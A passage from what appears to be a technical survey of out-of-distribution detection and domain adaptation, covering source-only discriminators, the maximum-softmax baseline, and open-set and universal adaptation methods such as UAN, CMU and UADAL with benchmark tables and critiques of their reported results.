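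Under these conditions the loss is lowest when the gradient length and the log-odds are both about 0.88, which gives an output of 0.71. Hu and colleagues measured a similar average gradient length, 0.872, on MNIST. A typical source image can therefore score no higher than about 0.71, and this score does not mean the image has a 71% chance of coming from the source.

The main tests used each class of a dataset in turn as the source and the other nine classes as unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the average AUROC in percent. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The third row gives results with an ordinary penalty on the squared weights instead of the gradient penalty.

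| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 55.4 | 57.1 | 52.6 |
| With gradient penalty | 80.9 | 76.1 | 55.3 |
| With weight penalty and normalised inputs | 91.4 | 90.1 | 66.7 |
| With gradient penalty and normalised inputs (HRN) | 97.6 | 92.8 | 71.3 |

*HRN* (2020) did barely better than guessing when trained with cross-entropy alone. Adding the gradient penalty raised its AUROC by 25.5 points on MNIST and 19.0 on Fashion-MNIST, and normalising the inputs then added about 17 points on each. On CIFAR-10, the penalty added only 2.6 points and normalisation added 16. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that without normalisation the method does worse than most of its competitors, and asked how they would do with normalised inputs. The full method beat the best competitor by only 0.1 points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and by 2 points on CIFAR-10.

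The same referee objected that choosing λ and n by grid search uses information about the unfamiliar classes. Hu and colleagues ran the search on MNIST and used those values in all their experiments, so the problem mainly affects the MNIST result.

On CIFAR-10, better features made more difference than any change to the loss. HRN's AUROC rose to 96.6% when it used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet without 229 classes that resemble those in CIFAR-10. When Hu and colleagues contaminated the training data with images of other classes at a ratio of 20%, the AUROC on MNIST fell only from 97.6% to 92.7%.

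### A second classifier as the source score

Shen and colleagues use HRN in some experiments but prefer a method based on the margin disparity discrepancy (MDD). With two domains, MDD trains an auxiliary classifier to agree with the label classifier on source images and disagree with it on target images. Without target images, only the first half of this objective remains:

L = −average over source of log r(x),

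where r(x) is the probability that the auxiliary classifier gives to the label classifier's predicted class. After training, r(x) serves as the source score.

The auxiliary classifier can no longer give the same answer for every image, because the label classifier predicts different digits for different images. But the label classifier is right about nearly all of its training images, so its predictions on them are almost the same as the true labels. The auxiliary classifier is therefore a second digit classifier trained on the same features, and nothing in its training separates digits from other inputs. The score r(x) is its confidence in the label classifier's prediction.

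If the two classifiers had the same weights, r(x) would equal the label classifier's highest class probability, but the scores differ when the classifiers disagree. For example, if the label classifier gives two classes the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the auxiliary classifier gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the label classifier's confidence is 0.6 but r is 0.3. Maximum classifier discrepancy also treats disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity, but it trains its classifiers to disagree on target images. Classifiers trained on source data alone disagree only by chance, and more source data will probably make them more alike. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in a classifier that averages over many plausible sets of weights. As the training data grew, the plausible weights converged, and detection got worse until it approached that of a single classifier.

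### The maximum-softmax detector

The *softmax* function turns a classifier's scores into class probabilities, and the maximum-softmax detector flags an input if the highest probability is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) as a simple standard for other detectors to beat. The detector is the natural comparison for r(x) because it needs no second classifier.

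The table gives their results for a network trained on MNIST, in percent. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets.

| Unfamiliar images | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 86 | 96 |
| notMNIST letters | 92 | 85 |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 87 | 95 |
| Gaussian noise | 91 | 90 |
| Uniform noise | 83 | 99 |

The network's confidence in its predicted digit averaged 91% on images of pure Gaussian noise, yet the detector separated the noise from real digits fairly well because the network's confidence was usually even higher on real digits. The order of the scores therefore helps to distinguish noise from digits, even though the scores are misleading as probabilities.

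A low score can also have more than one cause. The network's average confidence was 86% on both misclassified test digits and Omniglot characters, so the detector cannot distinguish a badly written digit from a character of another alphabet. The detector was less reliable when the change was subtle. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for blogs, which are closer to newspaper style.

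Confidence is also easy to manipulate. Hein and colleagues altered noise images to raise an MNIST classifier's confidence, which increased its average confidence to 100% and lowered the AUROC to 3.1%. They also tested their theorem about high confidence far from the data by multiplying random noise images by a constant until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of only 1.5. After they moved the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the images.

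Training on noise altered in this way raised the AUROC for such noise to 99.2%. For handwritten letters, which look much more like digits, the AUROC rose only from 88.3% to 91.2%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far enough from the training data. The guarantee covers only distant inputs, so it does not help with a letter B that resembles an 8.

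Hein and colleagues' theorem also implies that r(x) is close to either 0 or 1 far from the data, where the label classifier and the auxiliary classifier each give nearly all the probability to one class. r(x) is close to 1 if that class is the same for both and close to 0 otherwise. Agreement is probably more common, since the auxiliary classifier has learned to copy the label classifier.

Li and colleagues argue that confidence is the wrong measure for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, because being unsure which known class an input belongs to is different from being unsure whether it belongs to any. An untidy digit that could be a 4 or a 9 gets low confidence even though it is familiar. ImageNet photographs that show objects of several classes cause the same problem, and confidence-based scores separated them from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14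 ImageNet classifiers, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

Sometimes the features lack the information needed to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then tested it on dogs. The network did not need features that distinguish cats from dogs to tell cats from vehicles, and the features of the two animals overlapped heavily. A detector that measured distance from the known classes had an AUROC of 53.7%. A source-only discriminator trained on the same features, with either HRN or the MDD loss, would face the same overlap.

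### The double-head algorithm

Shen and colleagues developed their source-only discriminator for continual domain adaptation, where most of the source data are gone by the time the target data arrive. An ordinary domain discriminator can then be trained on only a few stored source images, so its estimate of the distance between the domains has a large sampling error. Shen and colleagues therefore put two discriminator heads on the same feature extractor. One is trained on the full source data while they are available, and the other is trained later on the stored images and the target data.

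The algorithm has these steps:

1. Train the feature extractor and label classifier on labelled source images.
2. Freeze both and train the source-only discriminator on the source features, with either HRN or the MDD loss. Then freeze it too.
3. Store a few labelled images of each class and discard the rest of the source data.
4. When the target data arrive, train a new discriminator to separate the stored source images from the target images.
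5. At each step, add the log-odds of the two discriminators to get a combined output. Update the feature extractor to raise the combined discriminator's loss, and update it and the label classifier to lower the label loss on the stored images.

Steps 4 and 5 alternate during adaptation. With a_s for the log-odds of the source-only discriminator and a_t for those of the new one, the combined output is

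D = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a_s + a_t))).

Adding the two discriminators' log-odds multiplies their odds. If the source-only discriminator outputs 0.9 for a target image and the new one outputs 0.2, their odds are 9 and 0.25. The product is 2.25, which gives a combined output of 0.69. The MDD version adds the two heads' class scores, applies the softmax to the sum, and uses the probability of the predicted class.

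The source-only discriminator influences the features in two ways. First, the slope of a_s adds a term to the reversed gradient that moves target features toward higher source-only scores. Second, the value of a_s changes the strength of the gradient. For example, if the new discriminator alone outputs 0.001 for a target feature, gradient reversal barely moves that feature. If a_s is 3, the combined output is about 0.02, and the push from the new discriminator is about 20 times stronger.

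The second effect does not require the source-only discriminator to tell inputs apart. A network that gave every input log-odds of 3 would reduce saturation for target features just as well, although it would also weaken the push on source features. Some of the benefit could therefore come from simply shifting the log-odds. Replacing the source-only discriminator with a constant would separate the two effects, but Shen and colleagues do not report this control.

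### High source scores and low target scores

Shen and colleagues' main theorem bounds the difference between the adversarial loss measured on samples and its true value. It uses the source-only discriminator's margin, which is the discriminator's score for the label classifier's predicted class minus its highest score for any other class. The theorem assumes that this margin is at least ε_s on every source input and at most ε_t on every target input.

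The bound contains one term for each domain that depends on the number of examples and the flexibility of the networks. The source-only discriminator changes how much each term counts. If the new discriminator's output is close to 0.5 everywhere, the two multipliers simplify to

source: 4 / (e^(ε_s) + 1), target: 4e^(ε_t) / (e^(ε_t) + 1).

When both margins are zero, each multiplier is 2. When ε_s = 3 and ε_t = −3, both fall to 0.19. High source scores and low target scores thus reduce the sampling error on both sides.

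But the bound can also improve when the source-only discriminator gives everything a high score. With ε_s = ε_t = 3, the source multiplier is 0.19 and the target multiplier is 3.8. Suppose there are 100 stored source images and 10,000 target images, and each term shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so that the source term is ten times the target term before multiplication. In units of the target term, the total falls from 22 to 5.7, even though the discriminator cannot tell the domains apart. Shen and colleagues describe this as trading source error for target error, which is worthwhile when source images are scarce. They also warn that training the source-only discriminator for too long raises ε_t.

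The theorem assumes the margins. One-class training would have to produce the low target scores, but it never uses target images and has no term that lowers their scores. If the style changes only mildly, the source-only discriminator may well score target images almost as high as source images.

A second result bounds the combined method's target error in the same form as MDD's bound. In the proof, the new discriminator can compensate for the frozen one, so their sum can still be any function in the class. In the algorithm, however, the new discriminator minimises its own loss instead of the loss of the sum, so it is not trained to compensate.

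A third result describes where the adversarial loss moves the features. One part of the loss is lowest when the domains match. The other falls as target features move from regions where the source-only discriminator's output is below 0.5 to regions where it is above 0.5. This fits that discriminator's intended role of supplying information about the discarded source data. But the derivation averages the two discriminators' probabilities, while the algorithm adds their log-odds. The derivation also relies on an approximation that is accurate when the source-only output is near 0.5, and training pushes the output on source data well above that.

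### Results on digits

The first results use HRN for the source-only discriminator, with λ = 0.1 and n = 6. The penalty applies to the gradient with respect to the features instead of the pixels. MNIST is the source, and the table gives target accuracy in percent with and without the source-only discriminator.

| Target | DANN, new head only | DANN, both heads | CDAN, new head only | CDAN, both heads |
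|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M | 58.8 | 78.1 | 59.2 | 80.3 |
| USPS | 60.6 | 69.1 | 62.3 | 73.4 |
| SVHN | 32.1 | 37.5 | 35.7 | 40.8 |

The second head improved accuracy in all six comparisons. The gain was about 20 points on MNIST-M but only about 5 on SVHN, where the shift is largest and the classifier still mislabeled most digits. Shen and colleagues report no error bars, so the small gains are less certain than the large ones.

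The table also has no row for a network without adaptation. Wu and colleagues measured 66.7% accuracy from MNIST to USPS with source labels alone, and Tzeng and colleagues measured 75.2%, each with a different network. Judging by these figures, DANN with one head probably lowered accuracy on USPS, and the second head may only have reversed that loss.

Shen and colleagues found HRN less effective here than the MDD loss. One possible reason is that their description of HRN does not include normalising the inputs to length 1, which accounted for much of its success in Hu and colleagues' tests. If the discriminator also has bias terms, as network layers usually do, the gradient penalty cannot prevent it from classifying every input as source.

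Further experiments varied the number of stored MNIST images from 8 to 128 per class. Accuracy rose only slightly as this number increased, which suggests that the source-only discriminator makes up for some of the missing data.

They also varied a weight γ from 0 to 1 to measure how much the source-only discriminator contributes, but the paper is inconsistent about which head γ multiplies. The formula is a_s + γa_t, which leaves only the source-only discriminator at γ = 0. The text describes γ = 0 as ordinary adversarial training without that discriminator, which corresponds to a_t + γa_s. Accuracy was much lower at γ = 0 than at larger values. This means the source-only discriminator clearly helped if the text is right, but was not enough by itself if the formula is right.

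The text's version is more plausible because it fits the result for SVHN, where γ = 0.2 worked best. Shen and colleagues explain that a small γ reduces the sampling error on the target side, and this follows from their theorem if γ weights the source-only discriminator. They give the range of γ as 0 to 1 in the published paper and 0.2 to 1 in the preprint. The preprint's range agrees better with the drop at zero.

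The source-only discriminator is sensitive to how long it trains. Shen and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.002 and one to seven passes through the source data. Low learning rates and a moderate number of passes gave the best target accuracy, and they chose 0.0001 and five passes. One would expect this from a loss that keeps pushing scores upwards. But they compared the settings by target accuracy, which a developer without target labels cannot measure.

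### Results on Office-31 and Office-Home

For the photographs in Office-31 and Office-Home, Shen and colleagues used the MDD loss and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and stored ten source images per class. Office-31 averages about 50 images per class in each domain and Office-Home about 60, so the stored images make up about a fifth of the source data in Office-31 and a sixth in Office-Home, which is more than "a few" suggests.

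The strongest competing method was DINE, which trains a network to imitate the source classifier's predictions on target images. The table shows averages over the six domain pairs in Office-31 and the twelve in Office-Home. "Forgetting" is the drop in accuracy on the source after adaptation, in percentage points.

| Method | Office-31 accuracy | Office-31 forgetting | Office-Home accuracy | Office-Home forgetting |
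|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINE | 86.5 | 3.3 | 69.7 | 7.2 |
| Double-head | 88.1 | 2.0 | 71.0 | 3.3 |
| Double-head, then distillation | 89.3 | – | 72.5 | – |
| Adversarial training with all source data | 89.2 | – | 71.8 | – |

With ten images per class, the double-head method came within about one point of adversarial training on the full source data. Distillation, a further stage in which the model trains on the target to imitate a teacher network's predictions, eliminated the difference.

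In their abstract, Shen and colleagues claim an improvement of more than 2% on all target tasks, but without distillation their method beat DINE by more than 2 percentage points on only four of the eighteen pairings. It did slightly worse than DINE on one, from clip art to real photographs in Office-Home. With distillation, it led by more than 2 points on fifteen.

Forgetting on Office-Home fell from 7.2 to 3.3 points, but it is unclear how much of this is due to the source-only discriminator. The double-head method also keeps training the label classifier on stored source images with their true labels, which should reduce forgetting on its own, while DINE was designed to adapt without any source data. Shen and colleagues do not report forgetting for a version that uses the stored images but only one discriminator.

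### Use as an out-of-distribution detector

Shen and colleagues describe the source-only discriminator as a score of the degree to which an input belongs to the source distribution, but they tested only target accuracy and forgetting, not detection. All target classes also occur in the source, and the paper gives no AUROC or false-alarm rate for unfamiliar inputs. Hu and colleagues do report detection results, but they used normalised inputs and, in the image tests, a single class as the source, so their results do not show how well Shen and colleagues' discriminator would detect unfamiliar inputs.

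Better adaptation is also weak evidence that a discriminator detects out-of-distribution inputs well. Shifting the log-odds can strengthen the training signal even if every input gets the same score, and a direction that helps move coloured digits towards plain ones may not separate digits from letters.

A single score has difficulty distinguishing the two senses of out-of-distribution. Suppose the source-only discriminator reads one feature f and has log-odds of 2f. A plain 4 has f = 1.5 and scores 0.95. A coloured 4 and a coloured letter B both have f = −0.5 and score 0.27. The discriminator flags both coloured images, but its score doesn't indicate that the label classifier should adapt to the coloured 4 and reject the B.

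Adaptation then changes what the score means, because the feature extractor keeps training while the source-only discriminator stays frozen. The same image can get different scores before and after adaptation. The adversarial loss trains the extractor to raise the scores of target images. If this training moves the coloured 4 to f = 1.5, its score becomes 0.95, as intended, but the letter B may move with it because the two images share a style. If the unlabelled target data contain such letters, the adversarial loss raises their scores directly.

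A developer could keep the scores stable by saving a copy of the feature extractor before adaptation and using it only for detection, but this requires storing and running a second network. With the MDD loss, the score is still a second classifier's confidence, so it should at least outperform the maximum-softmax detector on the same saved network to justify the extra training.

The full-spectrum test in *OpenOOD v1.5* would be the most relevant, because a detector trained on MNIST would have to accept plain and coloured digits while flagging plain and coloured letters. Running the test before and after adaptation would show whether raising the scores of coloured digits also raises those of the letters.

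## Adapting when the target contains unknown classes

Suppose the source contains only digits, while 30% of the target inputs are letters and the rest are digits. Under perfect alignment, the target features have the same distribution as the source features, which all belong to digits, so every letter is given the features of some digit. If the ten digits are equally common within each domain, each makes up 10% of the source but only 7% of the target. Letters spread evenly across the digits would supply the remaining 3% at each one. If the letters are concentrated at a few digits instead, they push some target digits onto the features of other digits.

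Adding "unknown" as an eleventh class does not remove the lower bound for differing class proportions, so the source and target errors still sum to at least 0.3.

Adaptation can also harm the known classes. It causes *negative transfer* when it makes a classifier less accurate than training on source labels alone. *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018) tested gradient reversal on Office-31 with ten known and eleven unknown classes. With features from AlexNet, an early image network, gradient reversal lowered average accuracy on the known classes from 37.1% to 22.7%. With the stronger VGGNet, it raised accuracy slightly, from 63.5% to 64.5%, so unknown classes do not always cause negative transfer.

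### Which classes the domains share

Let Y_S and Y_T be the sets of classes in the source and the target. Researchers distinguish four settings:

- In *closed-set* adaptation, Y_S = Y_T.
- In *partial* adaptation, the source contains every target class and some others.
- In *open-set* adaptation, the target contains classes that are missing from the source.
- In *universal* adaptation, either domain may have classes of its own, and the developer does not know which classes they share.

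The definition of open-set adaptation has changed. *Open Set Domain Adaptation for Image and Action Recognition* (Busto, Iqbal and Gall, 2019) allows each domain to contain classes that the other lacks. Saito and colleagues drop the classes found only in the source, because collecting enough varied examples of unknown classes is expensive. Most later work uses their definition.

Partial adaptation is easier than open-set or universal adaptation because every target input belongs to one of the source classes. The main task is to give less weight to source classes that are absent from the target, which is an extreme case of correcting for label shift. In the open-set and universal settings, the classifier must also reject inputs from unknown classes, without target labels to identify them.

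### Scoring known and unknown classes

Many papers treat all unknown classes as one extra class and average accuracy over the classes. With 20 known classes, a classifier that is right on 80% of known inputs and never rejects anything scores 76.2% on this measure. Fu, Cao and colleagues, in *Learning to Detect Open Classes for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2020), proposed the harmonic mean instead:

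h = 2 a_K a_U / (a_K + a_U),

where a_K is the accuracy on known classes and a_U is the share of unknown inputs that the classifier rejects. A classifier that never rejects scores zero. If a_K = 80% and a_U = 50%, the harmonic mean is 61.5%, while the average over 21 classes is 78.6%.

### Open-set adaptation by backpropagation

Saito and colleagues' method has no separate domain discriminator. The label classifier has an extra output for "unknown", and p_u is the probability it gives to that output. For target inputs, the method uses the loss

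L_u = −t log p_u − (1 − t) log(1 − p_u), with t = 0.5.

The label classifier and the feature extractor both learn the source labels. The classifier also lowers L_u, which pulls p_u towards 0.5 on every target input, while the feature extractor raises L_u through gradient reversal, which pushes p_u away from 0.5 in either direction.

The derivative of L_u with respect to the log-odds of "unknown" is p_u − t. With t = 0.5, a coloured 4 with p_u = 0.4 gives a derivative of −0.1, and the reversed gradient lowers p_u further, so the 4 moves towards the source digits. If a letter has p_u = 0.6, the reversed gradient raises p_u and the letter moves away from the source digits. The derivative grows in magnitude as p_u moves away from 0.5, so this loss does not saturate as DANN's does.

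Setting t = 1 would result in ordinary alignment. The classifier would be trained to label every target input as unknown, and the extractor could counter this only by making all target inputs resemble the source.

No label determines whether a target input's p_u starts above or below 0.5. The classifier learns from source training to give source-like inputs a low p_u, so the method works if known target classes look more like the source than unknown ones do. A known digit in a very unusual style may start above 0.5, and the extractor will then push it further from the correct answer. Unknown inputs that resemble a known class can also be misclassified. When the known classes were vehicles, the network labelled some pictures of horses as motorcycles, which Saito and colleagues attribute to the people who often appear in motorcycle photographs.

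The experiments use digits, with 0 to 4 as the known classes and 5 to 9 as the unknown ones. The two comparison methods use an open-set support vector machine, which rejects an input if no known class reaches a threshold probability. The harmonic means are calculated from the two accuracies, and all figures are in percent.

| Source and target | Method | Known | Unknown | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
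| SVHN to MNIST | No adaptation | 63.1 | 10.5 | 18.0 |
| SVHN to MNIST | Gradient reversal | 75.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| SVHN to MNIST | Saito and colleagues | 59.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| USPS to MNIST | No adaptation | 32.3 | 97.5 | 48.5 |
| USPS to MNIST | Gradient reversal | 92.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| USPS to MNIST | Saito and colleagues | 91.2 | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| MNIST to USPS | No adaptation | 77.9 | 89.0 | 83.1 |
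| MNIST to USPS | Gradient reversal | 40.5 | 44.3 | 42.3 |
| MNIST to USPS | Saito and colleagues | 94.9 | 78.0 | 85.6 |

When adapting from USPS to MNIST, gradient reversal made the network much better at classifying known digits but almost unable to detect unknown ones, as expected from a method that aligns all target inputs with the source. On the harder shift from SVHN to MNIST, Saito and colleagues' method detected most unknown digits but classified fewer known digits correctly than the network without adaptation.

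The features can separate unknown classes even when the "unknown" output fails. In a test with SVHN as both the labelled and the unlabelled data, the method rejected only 19.2% of unknown digits. A support vector machine on the same features rejected 93.1% and also classified more known digits correctly.

### The universal adaptation network

*Universal Domain Adaptation* (You, Long and colleagues, 2019) introduced the universal setting and a method for it, the universal adaptation network (UAN). UAN estimates how likely each input is to belong to a shared class, and weights the adversarial loss so that it mainly aligns those inputs.

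An adversarial discriminator does not reliably identify source-like inputs, because successful training drives its output towards 0.5. UAN therefore trains a second discriminator on the same features without passing its gradient to the feature extractor. This discriminator keeps learning whatever differences remain between the domains. If the features matched completely, it could not distinguish the domains either, so UAN relies on the weights to keep private classes out of the alignment.

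Let d(x) be the second discriminator's output, with source as 1, and let H(g(x)) be the entropy of the label classifier's prediction over K source classes. The weights are

target: w_T(x) = d(x) − H(g(x)) / log K,

source: w_S(x) = H(g(x)) / log K − d(x).

A target input gets a high weight if it looks source-like and the classifier is sure of its class. A source input gets a high weight if it looks target-like and the classifier is unsure, because inputs from classes shared with the target should look less distinctly source-like. UAN rescales both weights from [−1, 1] to [0, 1] for training. At test time, it labels a target input "unknown" if its weight w_T is below a threshold.

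Take ten source digits and a target that contains coloured digits and letters. For a coloured 4, suppose that d = 0.4 and the classifier gives 0.9 to 4 and 0.1 to 9. The entropy is 0.33, or 0.14 after division by log 10, so

w_T = 0.40 − 0.14 = 0.26.

For a coloured letter B, suppose that d = 0.2 and the classifier gives 0.5 to 8, 0.3 to 3 and 0.2 to 6. The entropy is 1.03, or 0.45 after division, so

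w_T = 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25.

A threshold of zero accepts the 4 and rejects the B.

### Criticism of the UAN score

Fu and colleagues object that the second discriminator is usually overconfident. It learns only from domain labels, and an image's style is often enough to identify its domain. If d is 0.01 for both coloured images, their weights fall to −0.13 and −0.44. A threshold of zero then rejects the 4 as well, and the order of the two images depends only on entropy.

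A weakness of entropy is that, with many classes, its normalized value differs little between a completely certain prediction and an even split between two classes. For K classes, the difference is log 2 / log K, which is 0.30 for ten classes but only 0.13 for the 200 source classes in Fu and colleagues' DomainNet test. Entropy also fails on confident mistakes. If the classifier gave the B a probability of 0.9 for 8 and 0.1 for 3, the B would have the same entropy as the 4.

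Their third complaint is about how You and colleagues measured success. On Office-31, UAN's average accuracy over the classes was 89.24%, but the harmonic mean of its accuracies on known and unknown classes was only 63.46%. With ten shared classes and one "unknown" class, these figures imply an accuracy of roughly 93% on known classes and 48% on unknown ones.

Fu and colleagues replaced the score with calibrated multiple uncertainties (CMU), an average of three measures from an ensemble of classifiers that is higher when entropy is low, confidence is high and the classifiers agree. The harmonic mean rose to 73.14% on Office-31, and from 40.98% to 48.25% on DomainNet. Adding the discriminator's output to CMU's score changed the Office-31 result by only 0.01 points.

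Lifshitz and Wolf (2021), in *Sample Selection for Universal Domain Adaptation*, got more benefit from a discriminator. Their score adds d(x), the output of the ordinary adversarial discriminator, to the highest class probability. They use it to choose which target inputs get pseudo-labels and on which ones the network should become less confident. Average class accuracy on Office-31 was 92.44%, compared with 87.84% when they used UAN's weight in the same method. Removing the discriminator lowered accuracy to about 90.0%, based on the six individual results (the paper prints 81.67%). Removing the class probability instead lowered it to 84.15%, so the classifier contributed more than the discriminator.

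These figures, however, are weak evidence of how well the method detects unknown classes. Lifshitz and Wolf report that accuracy barely changed in one Office-31 task as they moved the threshold from 0 to 1.4. Their score is never negative, so a threshold of 0 accepts essentially every input. Since accuracy hardly changes when the classifier stops rejecting inputs, it cannot show whether the classifier rejects the right ones.

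### Separating the unknown classes in UADAL

Weighting, as in UAN, reduces the pull on unknown inputs but does not push them away from the known classes. Unknown-aware domain adversarial learning (UADAL), from Jang, Na and colleagues, in *Unknown-Aware Domain Adversarial Learning for Open-Set Domain Adaptation* (2022), adds such a push. Its discriminator has three outputs, for source, target-known and target-unknown inputs. Let w(x) be the estimated probability that a target input belongs to a known class. The discriminator's losses are

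L_S = −average over source of log D_S,

L_TK = −average over target of w log D_TK,

L_TU = −average over target of (1 − w) log D_TU.

The discriminator is trained to minimise L_S + L_TK + L_TU. The feature extractor is trained to maximise L_S + L_TK − L_TU, which makes source and target-known inputs harder for the discriminator to recognise and target-unknown inputs easier.

Let p_S, p_TK and p_TU be the feature densities of the three groups, and let π be the known share of the target. The best discriminator outputs

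D* = (p_S, π p_TK, (1 − π) p_TU) / (p_S + π p_TK + (1 − π) p_TU).

With p_avg as half of that denominator, the extractor minimises, up to a constant,

KL(p_S‖p_avg) + π KL(p_TK‖p_avg) − (1 − π) KL(p_TU‖p_avg).

The last term rewards separation, but KL(p_TU‖p_avg) cannot exceed log 2 − log(1 − π). If 30% of the target is unknown, the reward is at most 0.57, so the extractor cannot lower its loss without limit by pushing unknown inputs further away. Jang and colleagues also prove that if the unknown features do not overlap with the others, the minimum occurs exactly when p_S = p_TK. Matching these two distributions still doesn't guarantee that each target class matches the right source class, and it forces errors if the proportions of the known classes differ between the domains.

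Everything depends on w. UADAL estimates it in three steps:

1. Train a separate classifier on source labels, and compute the entropy of its prediction for each target input, scaled to between 0 and 1.
2. Fit a mixture of two Beta distributions to these entropies, one for known inputs and one for unknown inputs.
3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an input with a given entropy is known.

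For example, suppose 70% of target inputs belong to known classes, and at some entropy the known density is 0.5 and the unknown density is 2. Then w = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.60) = 0.37. The final label classifier has an "unknown" output, which it learns from target inputs weighted by 1 − w, so nobody has to set a threshold by hand.

The table gives percentages averaged over all pairs of domains, with ResNet-50. Separate to Adapt is an earlier method that only weights the target inputs. The harmonic means are computed for each pair and then averaged, so they differ slightly from the harmonic means of the average accuracies beside them.

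| Method | Office-31 known | Unknown | Harmonic mean | Office-Home known | Unknown | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 87.1 | 68.3 | 75.9 | 52.6 | 77.1 | 60.7 |
| Separate to Adapt | 84.3 | 64.8 | 72.5 | 61.8 | 63.3 | 61.1 |
| Saito and colleagues | 87.2 | 80.4 | 83.7 | 64.1 | 66.3 | 64.7 |
| UADAL | 84.8 | 92.1 | 88.1 | 62.6 | 78.0 | 68.7 |

UADAL's advantage comes from rejecting more unknown inputs. Its accuracy on known classes is slightly below that of Saito and colleagues' method. On VisDA with VGGNet, UADAL reached 63.1% on known classes and 93.3% on unknown ones, with a harmonic mean of 75.3%. DANN did far better here than gradient reversal in the digit tests, but its result depends heavily on the network. With the smaller EfficientNet-B0, DANN's harmonic mean on Office-Home was 27.0%, while UADAL's was 64.1%.

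When Separate to Adapt kept its own weights but used UADAL's alignment step, its harmonic mean on Office-31 rose from 72.5% to 85.5%, which is good evidence for pushing unknown inputs away. The appendix to *Unknown-Aware Domain Adversarial Learning for Open-Set Domain Adaptation* lists three limitations: the method needs the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data at the same time, it assumes that the target contains unknown classes, and it assumes that these have higher entropy than known ones. A large shift in style can also raise the entropy of known classes, and UADAL would then push away the inputs that most need adapting.

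### E-ADDA

Gao, Baucom and colleagues (2022), in *E-ADDA*, extend ADDA, which trains a separate encoder for the target. They add a loss based on the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point lies from the mean of a distribution relative to the spread in that direction. For target features f, the loss is

L_M = sum over target of (f − μ_S)ᵀ Σ_S⁻¹ (f − μ_S),

where μ_S and Σ_S are the mean and covariance of the source features. With a single feature, a source mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, a target feature of 6 adds (6/2)² = 9.

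L_M is lowest when every target feature equals the source mean, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a distance between two distributions. On its own, L_M would merge all the classes, so the adversarial loss has to keep them spread out. L_M also pulls inputs of unknown classes towards the source.

E-ADDA has an out-of-distribution step, but it still assigns inputs from unknown classes to known ones rather than rejecting them. Gao and colleagues train a second label classifier on pseudo-labelled target data. When classifying an input, the method measures its distance from the source features and from the target features, and compares these distances with two thresholds. If alignment appears to have failed for that input, the second classifier labels it instead of the first.

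The image tests were therefore closed-set. E-ADDA's accuracy on Office-Home was 71.5%, compared with 71.3% for the best earlier method. Its six results on Office-31 average 96.3% (the paper prints 95.3%), compared with 91.1% for the best earlier method. In a test that transferred from emotional speech to arguments between couples, E-ADDA had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 93.1%, while a classifier trained on target labels scored 85.8%. Such a large lead is surprising for a method without target labels, and the two may not have been equally well tuned. Gao and colleagues report neither accuracy on unknown classes nor separate results for the distance loss and the detection step.

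### The share of unknowns and the choice of threshold

Raising a rejection threshold catches more unknown inputs but also rejects more known ones. CMU showed this trade-off, though its harmonic mean stayed nearly flat for thresholds between 0.45 and 0.60 in one Office-31 task. Saito and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they raised t, and their method's accuracy fell as they added more unknown images to the target. A threshold that works well for one mixture of classes may work poorly for another, and choosing it properly requires labelled examples of unknown target inputs.

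In late 2024, Fang and colleagues reran several methods with ResNet-50 on datasets whose classes differ in size. The source domain contained 45 of DomainNet's 345 classes, 50 of Office-Home's 65, and 9 or 10 of VisDA-C's 12. UASA, the method Fang and colleagues proposed, sets a separate entropy threshold for each predicted class. OVANet trains a yes-or-no classifier for each known class. The table gives average harmonic means in percent.

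| Method | DomainNet | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 19.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 |
| UAN | 30.1 | 8.1 | 46.7 |
| CMU | 47.7 | 42.7 | 30.7 |
| Saito and colleagues | 62.0 | 55.5 | 45.1 |
| OVANet | 66.4 | 57.6 | 48.7 |
| UASA | 70.0 | 61.1 | 52.4 |

In Fang and colleagues' tests, UAN did worse than plain confidence on Office-Home, although Fu and colleagues had measured 56.6% for it on the same dataset. Fu and colleagues used 10 shared classes, 5 found only in the source and 50 found only in the target, whereas Fang and colleagues used 50 known classes and 15 unknown ones. Saito and colleagues' method trailed both UAN and CMU in Fu and colleagues' tests, where the source had classes of its own, but beat CMU on all three datasets in Fang and colleagues' tests, where it had none. Differences in code and settings probably explain part of this, but a developer should test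 a method on the mixture of classes they expect.

Vision-language models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can classify photographs and sketches of known classes without any source training. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, and it scores how well an image matches a written class name. Rejecting unknown classes is still difficult, because converting the scores into probabilities over the known names again shows only how well each name matches relative to the others. A letter B may match "the digit 8" better than any other digit name without matching it well. Adding names for likely unknown classes helps only if the developer can guess them. These models also change what a benchmark measures, since a class missing from the source labels may have appeared many times in the captions.

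## Adaptation results under large distribution shift

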